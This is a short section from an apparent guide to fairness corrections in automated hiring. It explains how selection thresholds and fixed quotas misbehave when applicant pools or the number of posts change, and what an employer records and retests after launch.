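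### Monitoring after launch

A correction that passed the test can fail when the applicants or the number of posts change. Suppose an employer sets thresholds that select 5 per cent of each group, which fills 100 posts when 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. If 2,000 men and 1,000 women apply the next year, the same thresholds select 150 people for 100 posts. Someone then has to cut 50 people, and using the original scores to do so may undo the correction.

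If an employer always hires 50 men and 50 women, the two groups have equal selection rates only when equal numbers apply. With 1,500 male and 500 female applicants, it would hire 3.3 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. Shares entered into a re-ranking tool therefore need updating when the mix of applicants changes.

The employer can prepare for a budget change by testing each version at several capacities before launch, such as 50, 100 and 150 posts. After launch, it should record the number of applicants, approvals and hires in each group for every round, and any cases in which recruiters departed from the list. It should repeat the full comparison when the selection rate moves outside the tested range or a group's share of applicants changes markedly. If only the number of posts changes, it can use the stored scores to make the cut again, unless the correction depends on a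 particular capacity. If a vendor retrains the model, the employer has to repeat the whole procedure, because both the pool and the order of the people in it may have changed.
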